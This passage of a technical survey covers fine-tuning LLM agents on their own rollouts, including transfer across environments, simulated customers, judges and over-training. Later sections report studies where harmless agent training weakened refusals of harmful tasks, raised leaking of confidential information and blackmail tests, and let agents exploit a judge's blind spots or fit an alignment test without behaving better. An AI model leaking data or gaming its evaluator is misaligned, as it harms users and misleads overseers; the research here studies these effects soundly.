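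Changing the harness is a larger version of the same problem. One remedy is to train in several harnesses at once. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) continued training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on long office tasks in three harnesses with different prompts, tool formats and ways of shortening the history. The resulting model, Occamy-1.0, improved on tool-use benchmarks outside its pool of office tasks. Its strict pass rate on AutomationBench rose from 7.5% to 27.6%, and its score on VitaBench rose from 34.3 to 41.8.

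The recipe combined SFT, reinforcement learning and averaging two models' weights, so these gains can't be credited to SFT or to harness variety. The closest figure for SFT alone comes from one of the two averaged models, which was trained with SFT on at most about 15,000 runs. It scored 45.3 on WildClawBench, a test of open-ended office work, compared with 40.4 for the starting model.

### New kinds of environment

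Fu and colleagues also tested their agents at the fourth distance, on a grid world (BabyAI), laboratory experiments (SciWorld), planning puzzles (PDDL) and text adventures (Jericho). None of these environments was in Agent-FLAN's training data. The last column is an unweighted average of the four success rates.

| Llama 3 model | ALFWorld | Four other environments |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard chat version | 22.4% | 15.8% |
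| 8B, Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 8.6% |
| 8B, AgentRefine | 44.8% | 19.6% |
| 70B, standard chat version | 67.2% | 42.6% |
| 70B, Agent-FLAN | 80.5% | 15.7% |
| 70B, AgentRefine | 67.2% | 28.9% |

Agent-FLAN is the best of the three on ALFWorld and the worst everywhere else, at both sizes. Fu and colleagues think it memorised which action follows which observation in a few hand-built environments. In one SciWorld task, the goal said that a metal fork was near the bedroom. The agent looked for a "drawer" and a "countertop", which exist in ALFWorld but not in SciWorld, and then issued "task restart" repeatedly. It often got stuck in such loops, repeating a mistake whatever the environment replied.

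AgentRefine changes the training data in two ways to improve transfer. First, GPT-4o generates a wide variety of environments, each with its own places, objects and actions, and then simulates both the environment and the agent. Second, every run must contain at least two mistakes that the agent recognises from the environment's reply and corrects. Training masks the mistakes and uses the corrections as targets, as in STeP, where a larger model corrected an agent's wrong actions.

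Trained on 8,000 runs, AgentRefine averaged 17.9% on the four new environments. Without mistakes and corrections in the data, it averaged 11.9%, only a little better than Agent-FLAN, so the variety of environments doesn't explain most of the improvement. When the loss also covered the mistakes, AgentRefine averaged 10.0%, so masking them mattered much more here than in STeP.

In the 70-billion-parameter rows, the standard chat model beat both trained agents on all four new environments, which is a warning sign for transfer. But the table is not a before-and-after comparison, because Fu and colleagues trained most of their agents from the base version of Llama 3, which lacks the chat version's training in following instructions. That missing training probably explains some of the gap. Adding ordinary chat conversations to the agent data improved both agents' results in new environments, which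 supports this explanation.

### Training the reward model instead

PayPal started from a model that already had this general training, so the risk is that fine-tuning makes it lose existing abilities. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured that risk more directly in *AgentRM* by fine-tuning an agent on one of three environments (WebShop, ALFWorld or SciWorld) and testing it on all three. On average, the agent gained 20.3 points in the environment it had trained on and lost 33.0 points in each of the other two.

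Their explanation is that training on one environment's commands makes other commands less likely, including the ones that the next environment needs.

They then trained a reward model, which reads the state of a run and predicts how well it will end. The agent makes five attempts at a task, and the reward model picks one. Training the reward model on a single environment gave smaller gains there (10.2 points on average) but also raised scores in the other two by an average of 4.1 points. A reward model outputs a number, so training it doesn't lower the probability of any command.

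The training labels resemble the process rewards in *Watch Every Step!*, since each state's value is the average outcome of many continuations from it. The labels use both failed and successful attempts. Xia and colleagues trained a reward model on all three environments and paired it with an unchanged Llama 3 8B. On six other kinds of task, the average score rose from 47.0 to 56.7, although the score on the planning puzzles fell. An untrained model of the same size was useless as a selector.

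The drawback is that the agent needs several attempts at every task after deployment. This is fine for a web search, but a customer-service agent can't issue a refund five times and then choose the best attempt. A team could let the agent rehearse in a simulator and carry out only the chosen plan, if the simulator predicts the real service's replies well enough.

### Reinforcement learning at the same distances

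Reinforcement learning provides a useful comparison, though its results are not direct evidence about fine-tuning on successes. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO in five text environments. (Their "RFT" stands for reinforcement fine-tuning.)

Skills carried over well between easy and hard tasks in the same environment. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its success rate on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Training on hard tasks usually helped more than training on easy ones, and training on easy tasks first and then hard ones was best in most cases.

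Very little of the improvement carried over to new environments. Training raised scores in the training environment by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one, but raised scores in other environments by only about 3 points. Scores rose in 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unseen test environment, and fell in the other 12.

Xi and colleagues trace the differences to specific features of the environments:

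- Skills transferred when two environments needed the same one. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on SearchQA learned to write focused search queries, and its score in WebShop rose from 28.6 to 47.1.
- BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. The larger model came to depend on that list, and its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.
- ALFWorld and SearchQA accept only exactly formed actions and give little feedback on errors. Agents trained elsewhere seldom improved there.

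Training in one environment after another caused little forgetting. The larger model scored 86.5 on WebShop after training there and 86.3 after further training on TextCraft, a crafting game. It was also slightly better at TextCraft than a model trained on that game alone. After training in all five environments, the results were close to those of training on a mixture, except for some forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. This is more encouraging than the 3 points for teams that can train an agent in the environments where it will work.

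Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got a less favourable result with GRPO. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in one of four environments at a time, and its success rate in the others fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Their starting models already had some agent training. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop, and those new skills may have been easy to lose. That can't fully explain the drops, because more WebShop training also lowered the same model's ALFWorld score from 25.8% to 10.8%, and it had never trained on ALFWorld.

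The second starting model is relevant here because its extra training was SFT, partly on the model's own rollouts. Liu and colleagues combined expert runs from SciWorld with the model's own unfiltered runs in ALFWorld and WebShop. The model then forgot less in the environments that the mixture covered. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, its WebShop score fell by 11% of its starting value, compared with 56% for the model without SFT. But it forgot Sokoban, which was not in the mixture, more easily. After training on WebShop, its Sokoban score fell by 36%, whereas the score of the model without SFT rose by 2%. Because the mixture also contained expert data, the experiment doesn't show the effect of SFT on the model's own rollouts alone.

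Two simple measures helped agents transfer to other environments. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to half of the training runs, such as a monitor showing a shopping page in an ALFWorld room. Average success in the other environments rose by between 6% and 43% in relative terms. Letting the agent reason step by step during training did not always improve its score in the training environment, but it preserved more of its ability elsewhere. This is another reason for a team to check whether its step-level pairs include reasoning.

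### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

The contrast between modest transfer after reinforcement learning and large losses after SFT fits the well-known claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025). In one of the paper's two tasks, navigation, the agent followed written directions through a city one step at a time. It trained with compass directions such as "north" as its choices and was tested with relative ones such as "left".

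In the text-only version, the starting model chose the right step 80.8% of the time with the new vocabulary. Reinforcement learning with compass directions raised this to 91.8%, and further SFT with compass directions reduced it to 1.3%. The other task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. When the values of the face cards changed between training and testing, reinforcement learning improved accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0% and SFT lowered it to 3.4%.

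Chu and colleagues still needed SFT first, because it taught the model the output format that reinforcement learning depended on.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, dispute the claim quoted in their title, arguing that SFT usually gets much less data than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 sets of questions on other subjects. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem and raised the model's average score on those sets from 33.8 to 43.8. The usual SFT set has only one correct solution per problem.

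With one solution per problem, SFT matched reinforcement learning on mathematics but did worse on the other subjects. Hou and colleagues then enlarged the SFT set in stages:

- With about 39,000 correct solutions, the number that reinforcement learning had seen, SFT came slightly below it on the other subjects.
- With another 98,000 incorrect solutions, which brought the total to the same number of attempts, SFT did about as well as reinforcement learning.
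- With the same total, but 90% from a version of the model that reinforcement learning had already improved and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, SFT did better.

They attribute this to the variety of solution methods in the training data. They had a language model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, many of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often on other subjects. They also found that data from a model close to the student worked better than data from the stronger Qwen3-14B alone. This favours fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts over fine-tuning it only on a teacher's.

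Most of the best dataset came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't make SFT a replacement for reinforcement learning. A team without such a model has only its agent's original rollouts. Fully matching reinforcement learning also required dropping the success filter.

Output format may also explain some of what Hou and colleagues measure as generalisation. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably could not read most of the model's answers.

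Of these results, Chu and colleagues' navigation result applies most clearly to tool-using agents, because the ALFWorld rewordings caused a similar failure. An agent that has seen only one way of writing an action may write it that way where it no longer works. Hou and colleagues' conclusion that using more rollouts, and more varied ones, reduces memorisation agrees with AgentRefine's use of many environments. But Hou and colleagues tested single written answers, where no tool names change between training and testing. Their experiment is therefore no evidence that ten times as many PayPal rollouts would prepare the agent for a third service.

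### Refusing harmful requests

Agent training can also change behaviour it never targeted. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless web-browsing or coding runs, then gave them harmful tasks. All five models completed more of the harmful tasks after training. The table below shows the web results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

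| Model | Training | Harmful web tasks completed | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | 23.8% | 31.7% | 44.4% |
| | After | 61.9% | 7.9% | 30.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | Before | 27.0% | 3.2% | 69.8% |
| | After | 54.0% | 4.8% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before | 14.3% | 3.2% | 82.5% |
| | After | 57.1% | 12.7% | 30.2% |

Hahm and colleagues describe a trade-off between capability and safety, but the table shows two effects. Most of Llama's refusals disappeared after training. GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 hardly refused anything before training and refused slightly more afterwards. They completed more harmful tasks mainly because they had become better at using websites. The percentages fit a test of 63 tasks, which would mean GLM-4 refused only one more task after training.

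On the coding tasks, refusals fell in all five models. They fell from 19.9% to 3.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 40.1% to 37.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

Training weakens refusals partly by changing how responses begin. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Step-level pairs from ordinary tasks nearly always begin with an action or the reasoning behind one, so training on them makes refusal openings less likely. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained agent to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They propose automatically searching for opening phrases that prompt refusals of harmful requests only, which reduced performance on ordinary tasks by just 1.8%.

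The effect also occurs outside agent training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models after LoRA training on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, though the losses were smaller than after training on harmful data.

These experiments did not use the agents' own rollouts. RFT on an agent's own rollouts should shift the model less, but nearly all of the training targets are still actions. The success filter keeps a refusal only if the scenario counts refusing as success, so a team could add scenarios with harmful requests where refusal is the expected outcome. Some accepted rollouts would then begin with a refusal.

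### Leaking after harmless training

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) reports a side effect that such scenarios might not prevent. Dixit trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic tool-use runs at a time, then put it in a fictional situation that tempts an agent to leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
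| Harmless runs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless runs written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Runs with harmful steps, such as killing another agent's process | 24.9% |
| The same runs with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. The remaining steps still came from a model instructed to include harmful behaviour, and Dixit suggests that this left traces throughout the runs, perhaps in the choice or order of tools. If so, a critic that masks bad steps would miss these traces. The two sets of harmless runs used the same tasks and instructions, so the gap between them suggests the choice of teacher matters too.

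Dixit sampled 1,000 responses per model, but all to a single prompt, so the differences between models might change with another prompt. The training runs also contained no written reasoning, unlike those of most deployed agents. Dixit tested blackmail in the same way, and its rate stayed below 3% for every model. None of the trained models showed scheming in a separate set of tests.

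## Overfitting to the training scenarios

A fine-tuned agent can score higher on its benchmark without getting better at the job. Training may have taught it something that is true only in the benchmark, such as that customers always give their order number. An agent can overfit to the scenarios, the simulation or the judge. PayPal's held-out test changed only the scenarios, so it would miss much of this. An agent can also overfit to its own habits, becoming more reliable at what it usually does and losing the ability to do what it does rarely.

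### Many near-copies of a few scenarios

PayPal's 5,017 own-rollout pairs came from 157 scenarios, or about 32 pairs per scenario, compared with about 51 in the teacher's data. All ten runs of a scenario start from the same goal and the same facts, and the default customer states everything he wants in his first message, so a scenario's opening pairs are probably nearly identical. With about seven accepted runs per scenario and two passes through the data, the model trained on each scenario's opening about 14 times.

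Data like this can teach the agent the wrong rule. In the shoe example, the customer says he has $450 and the account service returns the same figure, so copying it from either one predicts the agent's final answer equally well. Training can teach the agent to trust the service only if some scenarios include a customer who is wrong about his balance; adding more runs of the same scenario wouldn't help.

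Held-out scenarios expose such a rule only if they differ from the training scenarios in ways that make the rule fail. Chuang and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 51 held-out scenarios. The two services cover 11 areas, such as cart management, wallet funding, and disputes and refunds. If the scenarios are spread evenly, each area has about 19, and people who write that many scenarios about one area tend to reuse patterns. If the scenarios came in groups of four variants, such as topping up a balance with a valid card or an expired card, a random split would leave about 99% of the test scenarios with at least one variant from the same group in the training set.

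The 11.7-point gain from GPT-5's data therefore shows that the student handles familiar kinds of request from new customers. That may be most of the job at a payments company, but the gain is little evidence of how well the student would handle a kind of request that nobody wrote scenarios for.

Li, Wu and colleagues' household agent scored 3.6 points lower in new rooms than in familiar ones after training on expert demonstrations, and 11.6 points lower after fine-tuning on its own successes. ALFWorld makes this gap easy to measure because it has separate test sets for familiar and new rooms. ScienceWorld also has two test sets, which *Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) lists as 194 tasks from scenarios seen in training and 241 from unseen ones. The same paper lists only one test set each for WebShop and a database benchmark. Most teams that build their own environment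 also have only one.

### Testing on the practice tasks

Patel and colleagues tested their web agent on the same 812 WebArena tasks it had practised on, so its gain is not evidence of transfer, even though only 58 of the tasks directly supplied training runs.

WebArena has 812 tasks generated from 241 templates, an average of 3.4 tasks per template. One template asks for the minimum travel time by car between two places, and an agent that trains on one of its tasks has also practised the others. Splitting the training and test sets by template would not fully fix this, because another template asks for the estimated driving time between two cities. When Patel and colleagues merged templates with similar wording, 136 kinds of task remained.

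The agent trained on both real and invented examples completed 31% more tasks than before but only 24% more kinds of task. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, since the agent had become more consistent at tasks it could already do, but an agent that had learned the templates would produce the same pattern. To distinguish these explanations, they could have collected runs from half of the 136 kinds of task and tested on the other half.

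Reusing test tasks can be reasonable. Because the filter used no correct answers, a company could run the same procedure on the requests its agent receives every day, with the goal of improving on those requests. The score would then measure how much practice helps on the practised tasks, not whether the agent has become better at using the web.

### Customers who say everything at once

PayPal's default simulated customer gives the agent all the details it needs, so the agent rarely has to ask a question. Its accepted rollouts will therefore contain few clarifying questions for training to reinforce, and a test with the same customer won't show whether the agent asks for details when a customer omits them.

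Real people are harder for agents to serve than simulated customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 tau-bench tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, and most general-purpose models were easier customers than the people were. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a person might only mention a return and a first name. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people.

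*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap. GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time with three leading models as the customer, but 63.6% of the time with people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the gap of about 20 points comes from comparing a stronger agent with a weaker one.

The agent's success rate also depends heavily on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference larger than many reported gains from fine-tuning.

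They also selected 18 tasks on which the agent's success with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, and tested them with real people. On the tasks it had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On those it had completed 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Each task's simulated rate came from only five runs, so chance explains some of the first gap. Simulation underestimated success on the first group and overestimated it on the second, and these errors largely cancel out in an average. Success was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that testing with one simulated customer would not reveal.

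### Does the customer gap carry into training?

An easy simulated customer inflates every agent's score, which may do little harm if all the agents gain equally. Training against an unrealistic customer is a bigger concern, because the agent may get better only with that customer.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on this. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter chat assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model prompted to play a person, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in real conversations with chatbots. Judges scored the assistants' conversations with each simulator from 0 to 100, and then 283 people compared the assistants directly.

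| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-playing model | Trained with the model tuned on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| The model tuned on human text | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second model tuned on other human text | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (share preferring it to the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing model gained 20 points when tested with that same model and about 12 with the simulators tuned on human text, but showed no measurable gain with people. Using a larger role-playing model as the user didn't help. Giving the role-playing model varied personalities helped somewhat but did not close the gap.

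These results may overstate the risk of overfitting for an agent like PayPal's. Reinforcement learning adapts an agent to its simulator over many rounds, while PayPal's agent trained on one fixed batch of data. Suh and colleagues studied open-ended conversation, and their two assistants differed least on mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong. Requests to a payments service are more like those tasks than like open-ended conversation.

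*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that tool-using agents trained by reinforcement learning with fully informative customers lost about 11 points when the customer began to withhold information. With another training method, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained with customers who withheld information did no worse with fully informative ones, scoring 84.1% against 82.3% after training with fully informative customers. The evidence comes mostly from one benchmark, and the customer's reticence was artificial. Phan and colleagues found an effect in the same direction across eight environments. They tuned a customer model on human conversations, and agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the customer when tested with each of nine customer models not used in training either group.

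When PayPal replaced the simulated customer with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5's student kept its gain, which rules out a quirk of GPT-5 as the explanation. But Gemini is also a helpful assistant told to play a customer, and Zhou and colleagues found excessive cooperation in assistants from several developers, so the gain could still depend on a fault that both models share.

With little extra work, PayPal could also compare the untrained and trained agents using its existing "ambiguous" and "confused" personas. These personas don't replace people, however. When Zhou and colleagues added a more humanlike persona to the instructions of a customer simulated by GPT-5-mini, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

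A test with people can be fairly small if the gain is large. With about 180 conversations per agent, a 10-point improvement is two standard errors above zero. Zhou and colleagues collected almost 500 conversations.

### Tools that always cooperate

An agent can also learn the quirks of simulated tools, which get less attention than simulated customers. In the shoe example, the search returns three pairs that are all white, under $150 and in stock, because the simulator generated the results to match the request. A real catalogue search may include a pair that is over budget or sold out, and an agent that has never received such a result has had no practice checking for these problems.

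Simulated error messages are another weak point. In the *EnvSimBench* tests by Liu and colleagues, the real tools returned each error as a small structure with a status and a message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually returned only the message when simulating them, so it matched the real reply on 15% of failed calls, compared with 80% to 95% for the other six models. The tests included only 20 failed calls, but the mistake was systematic. An agent that learned to recognise errors from one simulator's format could miss them when the real service uses another. PayPal could test for this by replaying a few hundred replies from its live services, with customer details removed, and checking whether the trained agent reads them correctly.

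### A judge with blind spots

The same judge selects the training rollouts and later scores the trained agent. If it consistently misses a type of error, runs that exploit this pass the filter, training makes them more common, and the increase raises the agent's score.

Training on an agent's own accepted runs makes false successes more common along with real ones. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds 7% of the time, and the judge passes about 16% of all runs, of which only 42% are real successes. If training raises the pass rate to 26%, the measured gain is 10 points, but the agent's true success rate has risen by only about four. The distortion is small for an agent that already succeeds often, and it grows if training also teaches the agent to cheat in ways that pass the filter.

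Hard checks can also disagree with users. Zhou and colleagues asked their participants whether the agent had completed the task. Of the runs that passed tau-bench's database check, participants rated 33% as failures or only partial successes. Of the runs that failed it, they rated 70.6% as successful. The participants were playing a role and couldn't inspect the database, so they weren't always right. Later audits also found faulty tasks in this version of tau-bench. Still, a filter built on this check would discard many runs that users considered successful and keep many that they didn't.

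Changing the judge is the obvious way to test whether the results depend on it. Suh and colleagues used two open models to score conversations during training and three different models for the final evaluation. PayPal's switch to Gemini as the judge is good evidence against simple favouritism, but weaker evidence against a blind spot the two judges share, since both read the same kind of transcript.

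A more sensitive test needs people to label a sample of accepted runs from before training and another from after it. If false successes rise from 5% of accepted runs to 12%, the agent has learned to satisfy the judge. PayPal's agreement figure comes from a single check on the judge, so it can't show such a change.

### Rare solutions disappear

An agent that trains on its own successes sees its common behaviour more often than its rare behaviour, and over several rounds the rare behaviour can vanish. Ding and colleagues call this tail narrowing. They illustrate it with a bell curve whose variance shrinks by a constant factor each time the model samples from itself. If the factor is 0.8, the variance after four rounds is 41% of the original, and the chance of an outcome more than two original standard deviations above the average falls from 2.3% to about 0.09%.

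The mathematics data showed the same tendency, although real training doesn't follow a bell curve. The models' own solutions were shorter than the original training solutions, used more predictable wording and covered fewer hard problems. With only one or two samples per problem, some models performed worse than they did after ordinary fine-tuning on the original solutions.

The simplest remedy is to sample hard problems more often, but this wastes most attempts. Ding and colleagues instead gave the model help on any problem that it got right less than half the time. They tried four kinds of help:

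- the correct answer
- a complete worked solution
- feedback from a stronger model on a failed attempt
- the first few steps of a worked solution, leaving the model to finish ("state reset")

Llama 3 8B trained with state reset averaged 41.6% on three familiar math datasets and 41.3% on three unfamiliar ones, compared with 36.9% and 39.1% for plain self-training. Sampling hard problems up to 128 times without help used four times as many samples and gave 37.6% and 39.3%.

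Showing the model the complete solution helped it answer 99.8% of the training problems, compared with 90.2% with state reset, but the resulting model was worse on the familiar datasets and slightly worse on the unfamiliar ones. One reason may be that the model skipped steps when it could see the whole solution, and then learned to skip them. Shen and colleagues' repaired travel plans carry the same risk, because feedback from the checker helped the agent write them. For agents, the closest equivalent of state reset is to restart from the middle of an expert's run, as Lan and colleagues did.

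There is a little evidence of narrowing in agents. Patel and colleagues' web agent could do three fewer kinds of task after its second round of training than after its first. The difference is small, and the second round's training data also contained more failures, so tail narrowing is only one possible cause.

After each round, a team can check for narrowing by counting how many scenarios the agent solves at least once and how many different sequences of tool calls succeed in each. If the average score rises while these counts fall, the agent is becoming more consistent but solving fewer scenarios, and in fewer ways. The lost sequences matter when a tool fails or a customer objects, and a benchmark that counts only completed tasks won't show the loss until then.

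### Training too long before reinforcement learning

Many teams fine-tune a model first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens if the fine-tuning goes on too long. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then trained both versions with the same reinforcement learning.

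| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss after fine-tuning | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy per token | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Average score before reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average score after reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 14.9 |

The over-trained model looked slightly better until reinforcement learning began. Its low entropy shows that by then it gave nearly all its probability to one token at each position. Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, which is of little use if the attempts are almost identical. Liu and colleagues also found that the over-trained model's weights moved less despite larger gradients, which they attribute to a loss of plasticity, the capacity to keep changing.

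The evidence for agents is mixed. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B on tau-bench. After reinforcement learning, the over-trained agent completed 70.3% of the Retail tasks, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained one. On Airline, the over-trained agent did better, completing 19.9% against 16.1%. They write that over-training hurt in both domains, but this contradicts their Airline figures. The Airline difference equals about two of the 50 tasks and could easily be noise. Over-training probably lowered performance on Retail, and its effect on Airline is unknown.

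To fix this, they average the weights of the over-trained model and the original one, then reset the few neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. Averaging alone raised the final mathematics score from 14.9 to 17.0, the same as with moderate training, and the reset brought it to 17.5. With a LoRA adapter, averaging with the original model means halving the adapter's contribution, so a team could try it in minutes.

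PayPal trained its agent for only two passes over the data, with a low learning rate, so the agent is unlikely to be over-trained. But the number of passes is a poor guide when the data contain many near-copies. A better check is to run the agent several times on each held-out scenario and compare the share of scenarios it solves at least once with its average success rate. In the mathematics experiment, the gap between the two was smaller for the over-trained model (11.2 points) than for the moderately trained one (15.3 points).

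### Fitting an alignment test

Training an agent on a test of its behaviour makes the test less informative, as it does with tests of skill. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well. Training directly on cases resembling a test of fictional dilemmas improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

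Less direct training worked better. When the model practised advising people who faced ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting in a dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should act and why.

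If a team added harmful requests to a training environment and trained on the rollouts in which the agent refused, the agent's refusal rate on similar requests would probably rise. The Claude result suggests that the improvement may not extend further, so the team should also measure refusals on requests of a different form, written by people who haven't seen the training scenarios. Training on the reasons for refusing might generalise better, but this is a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues' experiments didn't use an agent's filtered rollouts.

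### Why a used benchmark measures less

A benchmark score is useful because the tasks represent a much larger set that nobody can test in full. Training an agent on those tasks gives it an advantage that it doesn't have on the rest of the set. Its score then reflects both general skill and familiarity with the benchmark, and you can't tell from the score alone how much comes from each.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable as developers use it to make choices, even if none of its rollouts enter the training data. Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of an agent with different settings. Each score on PayPal's test has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 3.2 points above the agents' true level. Selection alone would therefore produce an apparent gain twice as large as the one PayPal measured for own-rollout RFT.

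### A checking procedure

A team that trains on its own benchmark can catch most of these problems with the following steps:

1. **Group the scenarios before generating any rollouts.** Put scenarios from the same template in one family, merge families that are paraphrases of each other, and hold out whole families. Hold out at least one complete area as well, such as disputes and refunds.
2. **Lock away a final test.** Use it once, after all choices about data and settings.
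3. **Measure gains on both sides of the split.** Score the untrained and trained agents on the training scenarios, on the held-out families and on the held-out area.
4. **Change the judge.** Rescore the same transcripts with a model from another developer, and have people label a sample of them.
5. **Change the simulation one part at a time.** Rerun the test with a different model as the customer, then with a less helpful persona, then with a different model as the tools.
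6. **Train with at least three random seeds.** Report every result and the spread between them.

The third step should compare gains rather than scores, because the two sets of scenarios can differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's higher pass rate on PayPal's held-out scenarios suggests. A trained agent that scores equally on both sets might still have overfitted. If it gains 15 points on the training scenarios, 11 on held-out families and 2 on the held-out area, it has learned to handle the areas it practised, and the team should write scenarios for the missing area before generating more rollouts. AgentRefine applies the same idea on a larger scale with its variety of environments.

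These checks can take more computation than producing the training data. Testing an untrained agent and three trained ones on 51 scenarios, ten times each, takes 2,040 conversations per set-up. With the original simulation, two other personas, another customer model and another tool model, the total is 10,200, more than six times the 1,570 rollouts that PayPal's agent produced for training. Rescoring is a good first step because it needs no new conversations. Once the team has used the final test, its scenarios are no longer untouched, so the next version of the agent will need new ones.
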